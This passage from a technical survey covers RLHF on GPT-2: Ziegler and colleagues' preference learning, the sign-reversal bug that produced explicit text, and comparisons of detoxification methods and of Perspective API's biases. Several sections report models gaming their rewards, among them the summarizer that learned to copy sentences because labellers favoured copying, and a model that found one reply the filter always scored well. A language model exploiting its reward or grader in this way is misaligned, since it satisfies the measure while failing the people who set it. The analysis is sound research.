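| He went back to his papers. | 1.0 | 46% | 0.55 | 26% |
| **He smiled and waved them in.** | 0.5 | 28% | 1.22 | 52% |
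| He asked for their names. | 0.0 | 17% | −0.17 | 13% |
| He told them to get out. | −0.5 | 10% | −0.60 | 8% |

The loss starts at −log 0.276, or about 1.29. A gradient step raises the winner's score in proportion to 1 − 0.276 and lowers each loser's score in proportion to its predicted chance, so the overrated first continuation falls the most. The table shows a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores, which reduces the loss to 0.65. In practice the step changes the network's weights, so the scores of other continuations with smiling constables rise too.

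Adding five points to all four scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of the reward. The researchers rescaled the reward to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's continuations, which kept the scale consistent.

The program then ran PPO for two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one continuation, with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward. The target distance from the original model was 10 nats for the positive style and 6 nats for the descriptive style. With 5,000 comparisons, people had seen 20,000 continuations, so the reward model scored about 100 continuations for every one a person had seen.

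The researchers tried to save computing power by having the policy and the reward model share one network. This failed because the policy trained on two million texts and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels. To train for as long as the policy, the reward model would have had to go through its labels many times, and it would have memorized them.

### Labels collected once or throughout training

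The simplest plan, which Ziegler and colleagues call offline collection, is to collect all the comparisons before reinforcement learning begins, using text from the original GPT-2. It has the weakness Christiano and colleagues saw in *Pong*, because the policy soon writes text unlike anything the labellers judged.

In the online version, labellers kept judging new text from the changing policy. The number of labels required before episode $n$ was

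$$l(n)=N_0+(N-N_0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right),$$

where $N_0$ is the number collected at the start and $N$ is the final total. Halfway through training, the program needed three quarters of the labels that remained after the start. If labellers fell behind, it paused. It also refitted the reward model 19 times during the run, each time starting again from GPT-2 and using every label so far.

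Online collection was hard to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the reinforcement learning stopped everything, and labels had to come back within about half an hour. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, some of that worker's choices had often gone into the reward model. The researchers concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches, training the policy with the reward model fixed before collecting labels on the new policy's text.

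### What 5,000 comparisons achieved

For the two style tasks, GPT-2 continued passages from novels. Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" one in the other. In the evaluation, three labellers compared each pair of models on each of 1,024 new passages. The table gives the share of passages on which most labellers preferred the model trained with 5,000 offline comparisons.

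| Compared with | Positive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained against a review classifier | 77% | – |
| A model trained with 20,000 offline comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| A model trained with 5,000 online comparisons | 50% | 48% |

Neither quadrupling the labels nor collecting them during training made a clear difference. With 1,024 passages, chance can move a result near 50% by about three points, and the researchers warn that separate training runs vary by more than that. GPT-2 probably needed few labels because it had learned a lot about tone from the web. The researchers cite earlier work in which a pretrained model learned to recognize positive and negative reviews from very few examples.

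The 77% figure is the most direct evidence for replacing a ready-made classifier with human choices. The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews, and the model trained against it sometimes wrote like a customer. One passage mentioned a great story about a local politician, and the model continued it with "I love that story. You should read it again." The model trained on human choices described the politician as a good man with a great smile, which is also positive but, unlike the first continuation, suits a novel. A classifier trained on happy and unhappy fiction might have done much better, so the result is stronger evidence against using a mismatched classifier than against classifiers in general.

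The labellers who judged the final models came from the same company as those who supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". It can show that the model satisfies the labellers, but not that they wanted the right thing.

### How often people agreed

The researchers measured agreement on choices among four texts, where two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

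| Who made the two choices | Positive style | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeller | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper attributes the 38% for the positive style to authors and labellers, but the detailed figures in its appendix assign it to pairs of labellers.)

If every set of four continuations had one favourite, and people who missed it chose among the other three at random, 38% agreement would mean that a labeller picked the favourite about 56% of the time. The authors would have picked it about 78% of the time. Even they often disagreed, though they had designed the task and were trying to be consistent, partly because all four continuations came from the same model and could be very similar.

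Random disagreement does limited harm because the reward model learns from thousands of choices and the errors tend to cancel. But the model also learns errors that labellers share, since these don't cancel. The Reddit column may reflect such errors, since labellers agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the researchers.

### A rule about offensive text

Under the instructions for the positive style, labellers had to treat a sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuation as strongly negative and avoid choosing it, even if its attitude was positive. This let the researchers put a written safety rule into the reward without building a separate classifier. It also avoided some problems of word lists, since a labeller can recognize an offensive scene that contains no rude words.

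When people pick the best of four continuations, their choice doesn't show whether a rejected continuation was offensive or only slightly gloomy. The reward model could still learn that offensive text was worse, because people also rejected it when all the alternatives were gloomy. But Ziegler and colleagues didn't report how many continuations were offensive before and after training, so their results don't show how well the rule worked.

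Their clearest evidence that the reward model had learned the rule came from the accident with the reversed sign, after which the model wrote only sexually explicit text. In normal training, the program maximizes

$$r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho},$$

with $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the original model. Reversing the whole expression gives

$$-r+\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

This rewards text that people dislike and also turns the penalty into a bonus for text that the original model would almost never write. The bonus soon becomes the larger term. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy always produces one string of random characters to which GPT-2 gives a probability of $e^{-200}$. The bonus is 20 points, while ordinary preference scores differ by only a few. Training would therefore end in gibberish, and somebody would quickly notice.

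The same bug reversed the sign of the penalty a second time, so the program actually maximized

$$-r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

The penalty again kept the policy close to GPT-2, and only the preference score was reversed. In the earlier example with neutral, kind and insulting continuations, this objective at $\beta=0.25$ raises the share of insults from 20% to 96%, and the insults remain as fluent as the original model's. OpenAI's model produced sexually explicit text instead of insults, because the instructions had told labelers to give such text the lowest scores. The researchers described the result as "maximally bad output".

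Ziegler and colleagues never published the faulty line of code. In a 2024 video script about the accident, a video maker who goes by Writer suggests that somebody may have deleted a minus sign from code that the program used twice, once for the penalty and once for the total. The penalty would then have changed sign twice and the preference score once, which fits the outcome.

According to the script, the labellers' efforts would also have made things worse. Each time they rejected an explicit continuation, the reward model learned more precisely what people disliked, and the reversed sign trained the language model to produce it. This assumes labellers were still judging text during the run, which the researchers' proposed remedy implies. The researchers wanted something like the cord that any Toyota factory worker can pull to stop the production line, so that a labeller who noticed the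 problem could have halted the training while the researchers slept.

### Summaries that copied

The other two tasks were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. These needed more labels, and the main models used 60,000, collected online. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those of the original GPT-2 for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. They even preferred them to human-written summaries, for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

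These results looked too good, and the researchers found the reason by checking how much of each summary was copied from the source. They also judged the accuracy of 30 summaries per model and dataset themselves.

| Model | Reddit: sentences copied | Reddit: accurate | News: sentences copied | News: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
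| Trained on human choices | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| Both, in that order | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |

Ziegler and colleagues call the model trained only on human choices a "smart copier", since it copied whole sentences but could skip a useless opening. It began with the first three words of the source for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that started with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also avoided copying such openings, so this is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

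Part of the explanation is that the instructions told labellers to mark down information that wasn't in the source but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences were usually true, whereas GPT-2's paraphrases often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. Labellers therefore chose summaries in which the original model happened to copy, and training made copying more common.

Labellers preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% of the time on news. OpenAI's researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the main point better. Some of the Reddit summaries were poor. The summary of one post about a singer was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a reader could reasonably prefer copied sentences to that. Poor summaries are a less convincing explanation for the news result. OpenAI concluded that labellers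 wanted to work fast and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". A labeller can see within seconds that a sentence appears in the article, but needs much longer to check whether a paraphrase is true and covers the main points.

The reward model had therefore learned to match the labellers' choices rather than the researchers' intentions. The robot hand in front of the camera had resulted from the same gap, although it misled its evaluators and copying did not. Copying can't fully explain why the labellers and researchers disagreed about Reddit summaries, because the researchers measured agreement on text from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied. The labellers probably differed from the researchers in other ways too.

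More labels from the same people would have reinforced the habit. The researchers suggested asking labellers an easier question, such as what was wrong with a summary or how to correct it. Two people might disagree about a summary's worst fault but agree that each had found a real one, which would make careless work easier to spot. A 2020 follow-up studied summaries again and supervised the labellers more closely.

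It is also unclear how much collecting labels online helped. Labellers preferred the online model to one trained on 60,000 offline labels for about 65% of texts in each dataset. But on Reddit they also preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, 60% to 40%. Doubling the data shouldn't make a model worse, so differences of this size may come from chance variation between training runs.

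### Learning from existing ratings

A German and Israeli group published a similar idea in the same month, in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019). The group used another team's ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Five people had rated each summary.

Most summarizers trained with reinforcement learning at the time used ROUGE as their reward, but it poorly matched people's ratings of individual summaries. The correlation between ROUGE-2 and the ratings was 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Of the summaries that ROUGE-2 scored as good, people considered only 41% good. The group's reward model reached a correlation of 0.51, and people considered 56% of its picks good, although its input was only the article and the summary, without a human-written summary for comparison. Training it to predict which of two summaries people preferred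 worked slightly better than training it to predict the ratings themselves, which gave a correlation of 0.49.

The group then used the reward to train a summarizer that selects sentences from an article and has a separate network rephrase them. Three readers compared summaries of 20 articles. They gave an average score of 2.20 out of 3 to summaries from the system trained on the learned reward, and 1.75 to those from the same system trained on ROUGE. The learned reward lowered the ROUGE-1 score from 40.9 to 39.2. The test was small, but it shows that summaries with higher ROUGE scores can be ones people like less.

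In Böhm and colleagues' system, reinforcement learning affected only the choice of sentences, so the policy couldn't learn to copy instead of paraphrasing, as GPT-2 had learned to do. Ziegler and colleagues let GPT-2 choose every word, which made their method more general but also left more room to exploit the labellers' habits.

### Attempts to repeat the results

OpenAI released code for the offline version, and later work with it suggests that the style results are easier to reproduce than the summaries. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a rewrite of the program that closely matched the original learning curves on both style tasks, although some of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or lost and had to be replaced. On summaries, the reward rose, but the smart copier proved hard to reproduce and the model's output showed signs of overfitting.

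The team also found that small technical choices could weaken the control on drift. Two popular software libraries implement the Adam optimizer slightly differently, and one version makes larger updates early in training. With the largest GPT-2, that version pushed one run 17.5 nats from the original model, although the target was 6.

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes one user's attempt to train GPT-2 to write better folk tunes in a text notation. At first, every tune received a reward of −1 because OpenAI's program gave that score to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. The rule was sensible for English prose, but the notation hardly uses full stops. The user removed the rule and collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds, but preferred the trained model's tunes in only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The user suspected that there were too few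 ratings, and also found the reward model easy to fool. Five thousand comparisons had been enough for cheerful prose, but that training could build on what GPT-2 had already learned about tone in writing, and it may have learned much less about what makes a tune good.

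## Reducing toxicity in GPT-2: reinforcement learning against other methods

Most of the groups described so far chose their own prompts, classifiers and raters, so nobody could tell from their results which method worked best. From late 2020, researchers could use a shared test, RealToxicityPrompts, to compare reinforcement learning with other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic.

### The test and its two measures

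Gehman and colleagues took the prompts from a public copy of GPT-2's training data. They picked 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of Perspective scores, which made toxic sentences far more common than they are on the web. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. A model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all.

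The first measure, expected maximum toxicity, takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages those maximums over all prompts. The second, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose a model writes just three continuations for each of two prompts.

| | Scores | Worst score | Any toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes |
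| Prompt B | 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | No |

The average worst score is 0.50 and the toxicity probability is 50%, although only one continuation in six is toxic. If the 0.70 score fell to 0.49, the average worst score would be about 0.40, but the toxicity probability would drop to zero.

Both measures also rise with the number of continuations, so results based on different numbers aren't comparable. This affects PPLM ("plug and play language model"), one of the first methods that Gehman and colleagues tested. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they generated only 10 continuations per prompt. On non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 17%, against 48% for GPT-2 with 25 continuations. But with 10 independent continuations, GPT-2's probability could have been as low as 23%.

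### Clean text and steering

The simplest alternative to reinforcement learning is to continue pretraining on low-toxicity text, which researchers call domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). When Gehman and colleagues did this with about 150,000 documents that had low toxicity scores, the small GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of rude words lowered it only to 43%.

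Other methods keep GPT-2's weights fixed and change how the program picks each word. PPLM shifts the model's internal state toward text that a toxicity classifier scores as less toxic, much like the steering against political slant described earlier. GeDi, or "generative discriminator", uses a second language model that can imitate either toxic or non-toxic text. Suppose a candidate word produces a continuation that is four times as likely under the toxic version as under the non-toxic one. If the two kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives an 80% chance that the continuation is toxic, and the program makes that word less likely.

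Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models. (This was a different group from the Liu and colleagues who worked on political slant.) They fine-tuned an "expert" on about 1.4 million online comments that no rater had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half of the raters had. With $P$ for the original model's probability of the next word, $P^+$ for the expert's and $P^-$ for the anti-expert's, the new probability is proportional to

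$$P\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Take the opening "You are such a" and treat everything except "legend" and "moron" as a single option. The researchers used $\alpha=2$.

| | Original | Expert | Anti-expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| legend | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| moron | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| anything else | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The DExperts formula has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$, with $\log(P^+/P^-)$ as the reward and $1/\alpha$ as $\beta$. But DExperts applies it one word at a time, so it accounts for how a sentence will continue only to the extent that the two extra models have learned to.

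DExperts uses the main model's word probabilities and needs no access to its weights. Through OpenAI's public interface, which revealed only the 100 most likely next words, it cut the toxicity probability of a version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%. Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough for it to reduce GPT-2's toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

### A reward trained to recognize identity groups

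If a toxicity classifier reacts to any mention of a minority, a language model trained against it could learn to avoid writing about Muslims or gay people at all. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to correct this bias in the reward before using it to train the language model. They called their method Reinforce-Detoxify.

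Their classifier was a BERT model trained on 1.8 million online comments. Besides predicting whether a comment was toxic, it had to predict the type of toxicity and which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations the comment mentioned. These five extra tasks were meant to give the model a separate place to record that a comment mentioned Muslims, for example, so that it would rely less on that fact when predicting toxicity. Training began with the five extra tasks, which were harder, and added the toxicity task after two passes through the data.

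The extra questions raised the classifier's F1 score on toxicity from 0.766 to 0.894, a large gain. But the researchers had set out to reduce false alarms on harmless comments about minorities, and the comparison didn't measure how often those occurred.

They then trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty, aiming for a distance of 18 nats from the original model. PPO usually uses a second network to predict rewards and provide a baseline. They instead had GPT-2 generate a continuation by choosing the most probable token at each step, and used that continuation's reward as the baseline. Training therefore made a sampled continuation more likely only if its reward was higher than the baseline. When they removed the KL penalty, the model produced strings such as "prec prec prec".

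| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 70.0% | 23.4% |
| PPLM | 65.7% | 33.7% |
| DExperts | 66.8% | 21.6% |
| DAPT | 45.4% | 13.9% |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 4.0% | 0.5% |

These figures come from 20 continuations per prompt and 2,000 prompts of each type. Reinforce-Detoxify's drop in toxicity is too large to dismiss, and Perspective graded the output, while a different model supplied the reward. Reinforce-Detoxify's lead over the other methods is less certain, because DExperts barely improved on GPT-2 here, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 52% to about 13% with a larger GPT-2. Either DExperts works much worse with the small model as its base, or the rerun didn't achieve its best performance.

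Faal and colleagues also used prompts from Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders, ethnic groups and religions. GPT-2's toxicity probability on these prompts ranged from 37% to 52% across groups, and fell to between 1.8% and 3.4% after training. Perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion.

Low toxicity on such prompts doesn't mean that the model writes well about these groups. After training, it continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with a remark about a film, its studio and the key players in the project. This continuation is harmless, but a model that had learned to change the subject would score just as well. The researchers also didn't train a second GPT-2 against the plain classifier, so we can't tell from their results whether the five extra questions affected the text.

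### Quark: sorting samples and asking for the best

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) kept the reward but dropped the policy-gradient update. They started with GPT-2 Large, the size Ziegler and colleagues had used, and repeated three steps.

1. Generate continuations of 85,000 training prompts, score them with Perspective and add them to a pool.
2. Sort the pool by reward and divide it into five equal groups. Each group has its own label, a special token placed before the prompt.
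3. Train the model to predict the words of each continuation, given its label.

From the second round on, the program puts the best label before every prompt when it generates new samples. It does the same when the finished model is in use. For a continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$ with label $k$, training maximizes

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,k)-\beta\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\rho$ is the original model's distribution over the next word and $\pi$ is the new model's. The first term is ordinary next-word training. The second is a KL penalty, but it runs in the opposite direction from the one that Ziegler and colleagues used, and the program computes it exactly over the whole vocabulary at each word.

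The model trains on insults too, but only when they are preceded by the worst label, so it learns how the groups differ. The labels are relative to the other samples in the pool. A continuation with a reward of 0.8 may start in the second-best group and drop to a middle group as better samples are added, so the best label comes to mark less and less toxic text.

Gehman and colleagues had already tried labeling web documents as toxic or non-toxic and requesting non-toxic text at generation. This reduced the probability of toxicity only from 48% to 44%. Lu and colleagues' tests of several reduced versions of Quark suggest why the full method worked so much better.

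| Version | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Only the original model generates samples | 18.3% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| Training on the best group only | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| No KL penalty | 3.1% | 13.3 | 0.79 |

The last column shows the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words in a prompt's continuations, relative to the length of the text. Sampling from the model as it improved made a big difference. Training on the best group alone produced the least toxic text, but also made it much more repetitive.

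Removing the KL penalty made little difference to Quark, although it had ruined the output of Faal and colleagues' model. A likely reason is that Quark imitates only text that some version of the model has produced, and four fifths of its training is on groups other than the highest-scoring one. It has no term that increasingly rewards stranger text for scoring higher.

The labels create a new risk because anyone with the model could use them to request text like that in the worst group. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the parameters for the bad labels before releasing a model.

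### ILQL: learning from a log of comments

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) returned to a problem that Jaques and colleagues had faced with recorded chats, in which words that are rare in the log are overrated. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) learns only from words that people wrote, instead of taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary.

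One output of the network, $Q$, estimates the future reward after a particular word. Another, $V$, estimates how well things could go from the current position. To train $V$, the program minimizes

$$\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q-V,$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose the log contains two equally common ways to continue a comment, one worth 0 and the other −10. Their average is −5. With $\tau=0.9$, the better outcome gets nine times the weight and $V$ settles at −1, close to the best value in the log. An opening that often leads to insults therefore keeps a high value if a polite ending is also available.

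ILQL trains with reinforcement learning, but it generates text by steering a model fine-tuned on the log. It multiplies each word's probability under that model by $e^{\lambda(Q-V)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. At $\lambda=1$, a word that lowers the expected reward by 4 becomes about 55 times less likely, before rescaling.

The log for the toxicity experiment contained 4 million Reddit comments. A filter scored each comment −10 if toxic, −5 if moderately toxic and 0 otherwise.

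| Training of the small GPT-2 | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all comments | −3.51 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments only | −0.74 |
| Value estimates without planning | 0.0 |
| ILQL | 0.0 |

An average of −0.74 means that the filter still flagged between 7% and 15% of the replies from the model that had seen only clean comments. Learning from both good and bad examples worked better here, whereas Quark had produced its least toxic text when trained on the best group alone. The third row's method estimates the average reward that follows each word, without planning further ahead. It did as well as ILQL, which does plan ahead, so the planning wasn't needed here. Saleh and colleagues' more elaborate update had also given no advantage for toxicity.

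Planning helped more in a game where the model had to ask questions about a picture while avoiding yes-or-no answers. ILQL scored −5.57 with planning and −5.91 without it. An adaptation of Jaques and colleagues' Ψ-learning scored −10.05, little better than plain fine-tuning at −10.85.

A perfect score is somewhat suspect because the same filter supplied the rewards and graded the replies. When Snell and colleagues trained a model to win upvotes instead, it scored a perfect 10 on predicted upvotes and −5.00 on toxicity, with no variation in either. The filter therefore rated every reply moderately toxic, which may mean that the model had found one kind of reply that always worked. ILQL also has no result on RealToxicityPrompts, so it can't be included in the comparison below.

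### One table, several dates

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) reports average worst toxicity scores of 0.385 for GPT-2 Large, 0.314 for DExperts, 0.218 for PPO and 0.196 for Quark. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that DExperts reduces toxicity a little and that the reinforcement learning methods roughly halve it.

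But the scores come from different years. The DExperts figures exactly match those in the 2021 paper, and the PPO and Quark figures match those in Lu and colleagues' paper, whose Perspective scores date from January to May 2022. Both papers give GPT-2 Large a score of 0.527, so the list's 0.385 must come from a separate measurement. That lower baseline makes two detoxification methods, PPLM at 0.520 and DAPT at 0.428, look worse than the unmodified model.

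The likely cause is that Google kept updating Perspective. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found that newer versions usually give the same text lower scores. The table below lists each method with the paper its scores come from. Lu and colleagues ran PPO themselves, with the same reward as Quark.

| Method | Scores from | Average worst score | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Perplexity relative to GPT-2 | Distinct word pairs |
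|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2021 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 | 1 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 2021 | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 2021 | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 2021 | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 2.36 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 2021 | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 1.27 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 2022 | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 2022 | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

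Toxicity results are safe to compare only when they have the same date. DExperts beat the other methods of 2021, and Quark did slightly better than PPO, although Lu and colleagues didn't repeat their training runs often enough to give margins of error. Perspective's updates may explain part of the gap between DExperts and the two reinforcement-learning methods. A fall from 12.8% to 4.4% would take a large shift to explain, but GPT-2's own toxicity probability fell from 52.0% to 25.4% between the 2021 paper and the 2026 list.

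The perplexities in Lu and colleagues' table also seem not to be comparable across methods. They copied the other methods' figures from the 2021 paper but listed 11.31 for GPT-2 Large, where that paper has 25.45. They evidently used a different measurement for GPT-2 Large, and presumably for PPO and Quark too. The table therefore makes PPO and Quark look more than twice as fluent as DExperts. Relative to each method's matching GPT-2 figure, PPO raised perplexity about as much as DExperts did, and Quark raised it less. In the 2026 list, where GPT-2 has a perplexity of 25.57, the same PPO and Quark figures could instead suggest that reinforcement learning had made the text suspiciously predictable.

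### When the grader also supplies the reward

PPO and Quark were trained on scores from Perspective, which was also used to evaluate them. DExperts learned from human labels, and DAPT used Perspective only once, to choose documents. Using Perspective throughout training gives a method an advantage in this evaluation, since it can learn Perspective's mistakes along with its correct judgments. The toxicity columns therefore show that reinforcement learning is very good at lowering a given score, but not that it is equally good at making text less toxic.

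Human raters provide a check. Lu and colleagues showed them pairs of continuations and asked which was less rude or disrespectful.

| Quark compared with | Web prompts: Quark less toxic | Web prompts: rival less toxic | Story prompts: Quark less toxic | Story prompts: rival less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21% | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| DAPT | 12% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
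| PPO | 12% | 12% | 15% | 8% |

Quark clearly improved on plain GPT-2. On web prompts, raters saw no overall difference between Quark and either PPO or DAPT, despite the paper's claim that they rated Quark less toxic than every rival. According to Perspective, however, DAPT was ten times as likely as Quark to produce at least one toxic output in 25 tries. Quark's lead was more consistent on story prompts, which it had not trained on. Each comparison used at most 200 pairs, so the 14% to 10% result against DExperts could be chance, but the 16% to 7% result probably isn't.

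Raters expressed no preference in about 70% of the pairs with GPT-2. Most single continuations from GPT-2 are harmless, so there is often nothing to improve. If every continuation from a given model were equally likely to be toxic, GPT-2's 52% would correspond to a probability of about 2.9% per continuation, and Quark's 3.5% to about 0.14%.

The amount of computing each method needs may matter more than small differences in the scores. Training with Quark took about 100 hours of computing on graphics processors, and the trained model generated text as fast as the original. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that generating text with DExperts or GeDi takes two to three times as much computing as with the plain model, and that PPLM takes 40 times as much. Steering the model during generation, as these three methods do, is still the only option for someone who can't change its weights.

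### Steering methods in 2026

Researchers were still testing detoxification on GPT-2 Large in 2026, and the lowest scores in Yidou-Weng and colleagues' list belong to steering. Their method, Learning to Look Ahead, estimates before each word how likely the rest of the text is to stay clean:

$$p(\text{word}\mid\text{past, clean})\propto p(\text{word}\mid\text{past})\;p(\text{clean}\mid\text{past, word}).$$

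GPT-2 supplies the first factor, but calculating the second would require summing over every possible continuation, which is impossible with GPT-2. The researchers therefore trained a much simpler model, a hidden Markov model, to imitate how GPT-2 continues a text. It moves between a few thousand hidden states, each with its own word probabilities, which makes it possible to compute the sum exactly. GPT-2's representation of the text so far determines the starting state.

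The method lowered toxicity probability from 25.4% to 1.5%, while diversity, measured by distinct word pairs, fell from GPT-2's 0.87 to 0.85. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8, and generation took 14% longer. A GPT-2 trained with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse texts, had a toxicity probability of 2.6% but a diversity of only 0.76. Steering still has the problem of the shared grader, however, because the classifier that guides Learning to Look Ahead was trained on Perspective's scores.

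## What toxicity scores measured and what they missed

Many of the results on making GPT-2 less toxic depend on Perspective, which also supplied the reward for PPO and Quark. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. How much the results mean depends on how Jigsaw built Perspective and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

### From people's ratings to a score

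Jigsaw's method grew out of work with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and had at least ten paid workers judge whether each one was a personal attack. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments were attacks according to most of the workers who judged them, so the researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, where the share was 16.9%. Workers often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

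If seven out of ten workers call a comment an attack, it can be labeled 1, because the majority called it an attack, or 0.7, the share who did. Training on the shares produced better classifiers, even for predicting the majority's view. A classifier trained this way estimates what fraction of people would call a comment an attack. The best one used only short sequences of characters as input, and it predicted people's judgments about as well as the pooled opinion of three workers did.

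Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to Google's documentation, which ModsysML reproduces, three to ten workers rate each training comment, and if six out of ten call it toxic, its label is 0.6. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists two public collections of rated comments, one of about 160,000 from Wikipedia and one of about 2 million from Civil Comments, a platform that closed in 2017. Other researchers trained many of their classifiers on these collections.

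A high toxicity score means that most readers would probably object to the text, not that it is especially harmful. A mild insult that everyone recognizes can score higher than a veiled threat that readers disagree about.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies further problems. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the labeling instructions let workers call it toxic for either reason. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores using a collection of texts that was half toxic, so in ordinary text, where toxicity is rarer, a high score overstates the chance that a text is toxic. Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it or to whom.

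These weaknesses matter less when a moderator uses the scores to decide which comments to read first than in reinforcement learning, where nobody reviews a score before it changes the model. The team behind Perspective, on its research site Conversation AI, advised against fully automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

### False alarms on identity terms

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, a set of 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier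 that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would usually have been right.

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that an audit found the labels correct, but that the data had too few harmless comments containing words for identity groups. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles and tested the retrained model on 77,000 artificial sentences. Half were toxic, and the harmless half included sentences such as "I am a … person, ask me anything". The chance that a random toxic sentence scored higher than a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages didn't help.

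Perspective, the public service, also scored harmless mentions of identity as toxic. In 2017, Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* reported that it rated "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic. According to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the first version performed poorly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and Jigsaw made the fifth version perform more evenly across such terms.

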